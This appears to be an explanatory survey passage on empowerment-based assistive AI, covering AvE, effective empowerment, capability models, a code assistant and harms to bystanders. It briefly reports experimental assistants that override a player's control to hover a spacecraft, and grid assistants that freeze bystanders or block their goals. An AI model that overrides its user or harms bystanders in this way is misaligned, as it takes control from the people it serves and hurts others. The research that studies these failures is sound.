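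Yousefi and colleagues tested an instruction that set a *factual floor*, a list of core facts to give every user when relevant, while leaving tone and vocabulary free to vary. The age gap in naming drugs shrank in all six models. But with the instruction, Grok 4.3 gave shorter answers with fewer facts overall. Teenagers also heard about prescription drugs nearly as often as adults did, which may be wrong if the answers recommend those drugs. The researchers conclude that the list should take age into account, as it already did pregnancy.

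Estimating users' abilities also means collecting information about them. Keystroke timing can help identify a person and might reveal a tremor they have told nobody about. Asking users directly lets them choose what to reveal, but disclosure has risks too. Dash and colleagues cite a study in which language models ranked job applicants lower when they disclosed a disability.

A user can often say what they need without naming a diagnosis. In the study of live video, a woman with some sight in one eye was looking for a building's entrance, and ChatGPT directed her to glass doors. She replied that she couldn't necessarily see them and asked for another landmark. ChatGPT told her to walk towards the bright area, and she found the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in.

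## Does aiming to widen a person's options avoid the problem?

Because a system can misread what someone wants in all the ways described so far, some researchers build assistants that don't try to infer it. These assistants instead try to increase the person's *empowerment*, the influence that the person's own actions can have on the future. If heavy boxes block a corridor, such an assistant moves them without needing to know where the person is going. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with a robot that carries the person down the corridor and leaves them passive. But clearing the corridor is only useful if the person can get down it.

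### Options counted in bits

*Empowerment* (2013) defines the measure with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Here the message is the person's action and the received signal is what happens later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\,I(A;S'\mid s)$$

A is the person's action or sequence of actions starting from state s, and S′ is the state that follows. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much can be learned about the action from the later state. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what a person could do, not on what they want.

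*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach. Two reachable states give 1 bit, and each doubling adds another. Unreliable control lowers the figure. Someone choosing between two buttons who hits the wrong one 10% of the time has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

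### Clearing a path for an unknown goal

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for a robot that has to respond to a person in real time. AvE, short for "assistance via empowerment", instead simulates several random sequences of actions from the current state and calculates the variance of the places where they end. This variance can be higher when there are fewer options. For example, two exits 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while eight exits spaced a metre apart have a variance of 5.25.

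Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person trapped by blocks that only the robot could move. The table shows the results of 100 trials with the person boxed in at the centre of a grid.

| What the robot uses | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
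| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Cheaper measure | 100% | 6.7 |

Unlike the empowerment robot, the goal-inference robot relied on a list of possible goals. When the list was short and correct, goal inference worked better because the person reached the goal sooner. When the list was long or wrong, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, and neither of them made any progress.

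The researchers then trained software "copilots" for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used. Every copilot was rewarded for landing in the right place but could not see where that was. Some also received a small bonus based on the measure that takes less computation. The bonus raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.7% with a simulated pilot who chose the wrong action 30% of the time, but it made almost no difference with one who tended to repeat the previous action.

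Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each kind of copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher too, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The copilot had learned to steady the spacecraft, but when the bonus was too large, it overrode the player and hovered, because landing ends the player's options.

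This is good evidence that a system can help people without being given a list of their goals. It is little evidence about people with different abilities, because the bonus depends on the spacecraft's state and random simulated actions. A player who could press only one of the controls would get the same bonus as everyone else.

### Two rooms

Suppose a robot can take its user to either of two rooms. Room A has eight exits with round knobs, and the user can open two of them. Room B has four exits with levers, and the user can open them all. Every exit leads somewhere different, and staying in the room doesn't count as an option. The robot assumes that its user can open any door.

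| | Exits | Empowerment the robot assumes | Exits the user can open | True empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Room B | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |

The robot chooses room A and halves the number of places its user can go. The mistake is in the set of actions that the formula maximises over, which is a capability model. The robot made no estimate of the user's wishes, so it could not have been wrong about them. Underestimating the user can do the same kind of damage. If the robot's model were correct about the knobs but assumed the user could manage only one lever, room B would score 0 bits and the robot would again choose room A.

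The main illustration in *AvE* depends on the same knowledge. A robot controls four doors and opens only two, because one of the others is too small for the person and the last leads somewhere already accessible. A robot that didn't know the person's size would count the small door as an option. In the grid experiment, the robot assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring square. In a real home, that square might be up a step the person can't climb.

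A robot that infers goals at least observes what its user does, but one that calculates empowerment from a fixed list of actions will assign room A 3 bits of empowerment no matter how many times the user struggles with a knob.

### Measuring the influence a person has

Defenders of empowerment can reply that the system should measure people's influence instead of assuming it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) does this with *effective empowerment*, which drops the maximum from the formula and calculates the mutual information for the way the person actually behaves. The assistant learns to predict later states with and without knowing the person's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has. Knobs that never open a door add no influence, so the system can learn about them without a list of the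 user's abilities.

The method scored higher than the alternatives in all three kitchens tested in Overcooked, a cooking game. Its partner in these tests was a simulation trained to imitate people, not a real person. In the most cramped kitchen, the method averaged 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward and 5 for AvE.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for a Boltzmann-rational person. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so a person is as likely to want to reach a cupboard as the kitchen. It also assumes that the person and the assistant can together reach every state.

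Measured influence corrects the choice of room only if the user uses their options. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker on a summit with many trails down. The hiker has high *potential* empowerment, the maximum in the original formula, but effective empowerment depends on whether the hiker takes different trails. In the two rooms, potential empowerment is always 1 bit in one and 2 bits in the other, while measured empowerment depends on the user's habits.

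| How the user behaves | Measured in A | Measured in B | Room the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses all the doors they can open equally often | 1 bit | 2 bits | B |
| the same in A, but in B takes the kitchen door 90% of the time and splits the rest equally | 1 bit | 0.63 bits | A |
| always uses one door in each room | 0 bits | 0 bits | no preference |

In the middle row, the user has twice as many options in room B but mostly wants to go to the kitchen. The robot treats this preference as a lack of influence and takes them to the room with fewer usable doors.

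The robot could avoid that error by counting every door it has seen the user open at least once. In the middle row, this would give room B its full 2 bits. Doors the user has never opened would still be ambiguous, because an exit to a garden they dislike looks the same in the records as one with a knob they can't turn. A failed attempt would distinguish the two, but someone who knows that a knob is too stiff won't keep trying it. The robot then has to ask or run a test, which raises the usual difficulties of telling "cannot" from "does not want to".

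The measurement needs a record of what the user did in each room and what happened next, collected while the assistant behaves much as it will later. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a person's actions can be hard to observe and that their assistant has to learn by trial and error. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses stored recordings instead, which could spare a user some of those trials. But recordings contain only what people have already done, so they can't show whether a user could use the levers in a room they have never entered.

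### Options that matter to the person

Even with a perfect list of actions, a count of options can favour useless ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone wants. At each of three steps, a person can flip one switch or none, which gives them eight choices per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment in total. Another interface lets them achieve at most one of four goals, at any of the three steps. That gives 13 possible outcomes, or about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment gives them the switches.

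Ji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They prove that high potential empowerment helps with unknown tasks when the number of states is finite and the tasks don't favour any particular kind of outcome. But when people care about some outcomes much more than others, a highly empowered position may not help them at all. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer holiday destinations but which an assistant should not try to prevent.

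Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore bring goals back in without trying to guess which one a person has. For each possible goal g, the system estimates C_g, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, discounted for delay. It then calculates their power as

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. This would help in the two rooms if the robot had some doubt about the knobs. Ignoring delay, if it gave the user a 60% chance with each knob, room A would score log₂(8 × 0.36) = 1.5 bits and the robot would correctly choose room B. It would choose room A only if it put that chance above 71%.

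The measure can also take into account how well someone chooses. For a Boltzmann-rational person with equally good alternatives to the option they want, the best number of options is roughly

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ at 2, a person whose β is 3 should get about 19 options and one whose β is 1 should get about two. If a system mistakes the second person for the first, it will offer them 19 options, and they will pick the one they want only 13% of the time, compared with 73% if they had two options. Ordinary empowerment would keep adding options for both people.

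Making the capability model explicit makes it easier to inspect but no more accurate. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig say that their guarantees apply to a real person only to the extent that the robot's model of that person is correct. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking" about human behaviour. A robot that overestimates its user's grip gets a higher score for room A without improving anything for the user.

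Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose checking deployed systems by comparing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would do so by chance. This requires someone to label the goal in each interaction, which is some of the work that empowerment was meant to avoid. If a person has given up on reaching the garden, the record will not show a failure to reach it.

### A coding assistant that stops early

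*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. The method trains the assistant to complete predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point in existing programs, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the assistant is trained on the longest passage whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

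With one small model as the assistant, this training more than doubled the share of problems that a simulated programmer solved, compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and 78% preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. It also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some people may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less.

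The method uses predictability as a stand-in for influence. Predictable text can't have much influence, but some unpredictable text, such as a typing error, may not have much either. The method also assumes that the programmer can easily write the part the assistant leaves out. One of the scores in the simulations counts writing a token as five times the effort of reading one. For someone who types two words a minute, writing may take far more effort than that, and they might prefer a longer draft with a few mistakes. For someone who checks code with a screen reader, long suggestions could be the greater burden.

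### People the assistant isn't serving

Widening one person's options can narrow another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred the user's goal.

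The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The goal-inferring assistant froze bystanders who moved near the user, perhaps because it treated their movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so because its calculation treated the bystander's movements as random. It did harm in other ways, such as pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on that goal.

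An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user achieved significantly less. Yang and colleagues note that this remedy requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are several. For example, a robot might move a chair out of its user's way and into the only gap wide enough for a housemate's wheelchair. If the robot assumes that everyone can step around a chair, it will record no loss to the housemate.
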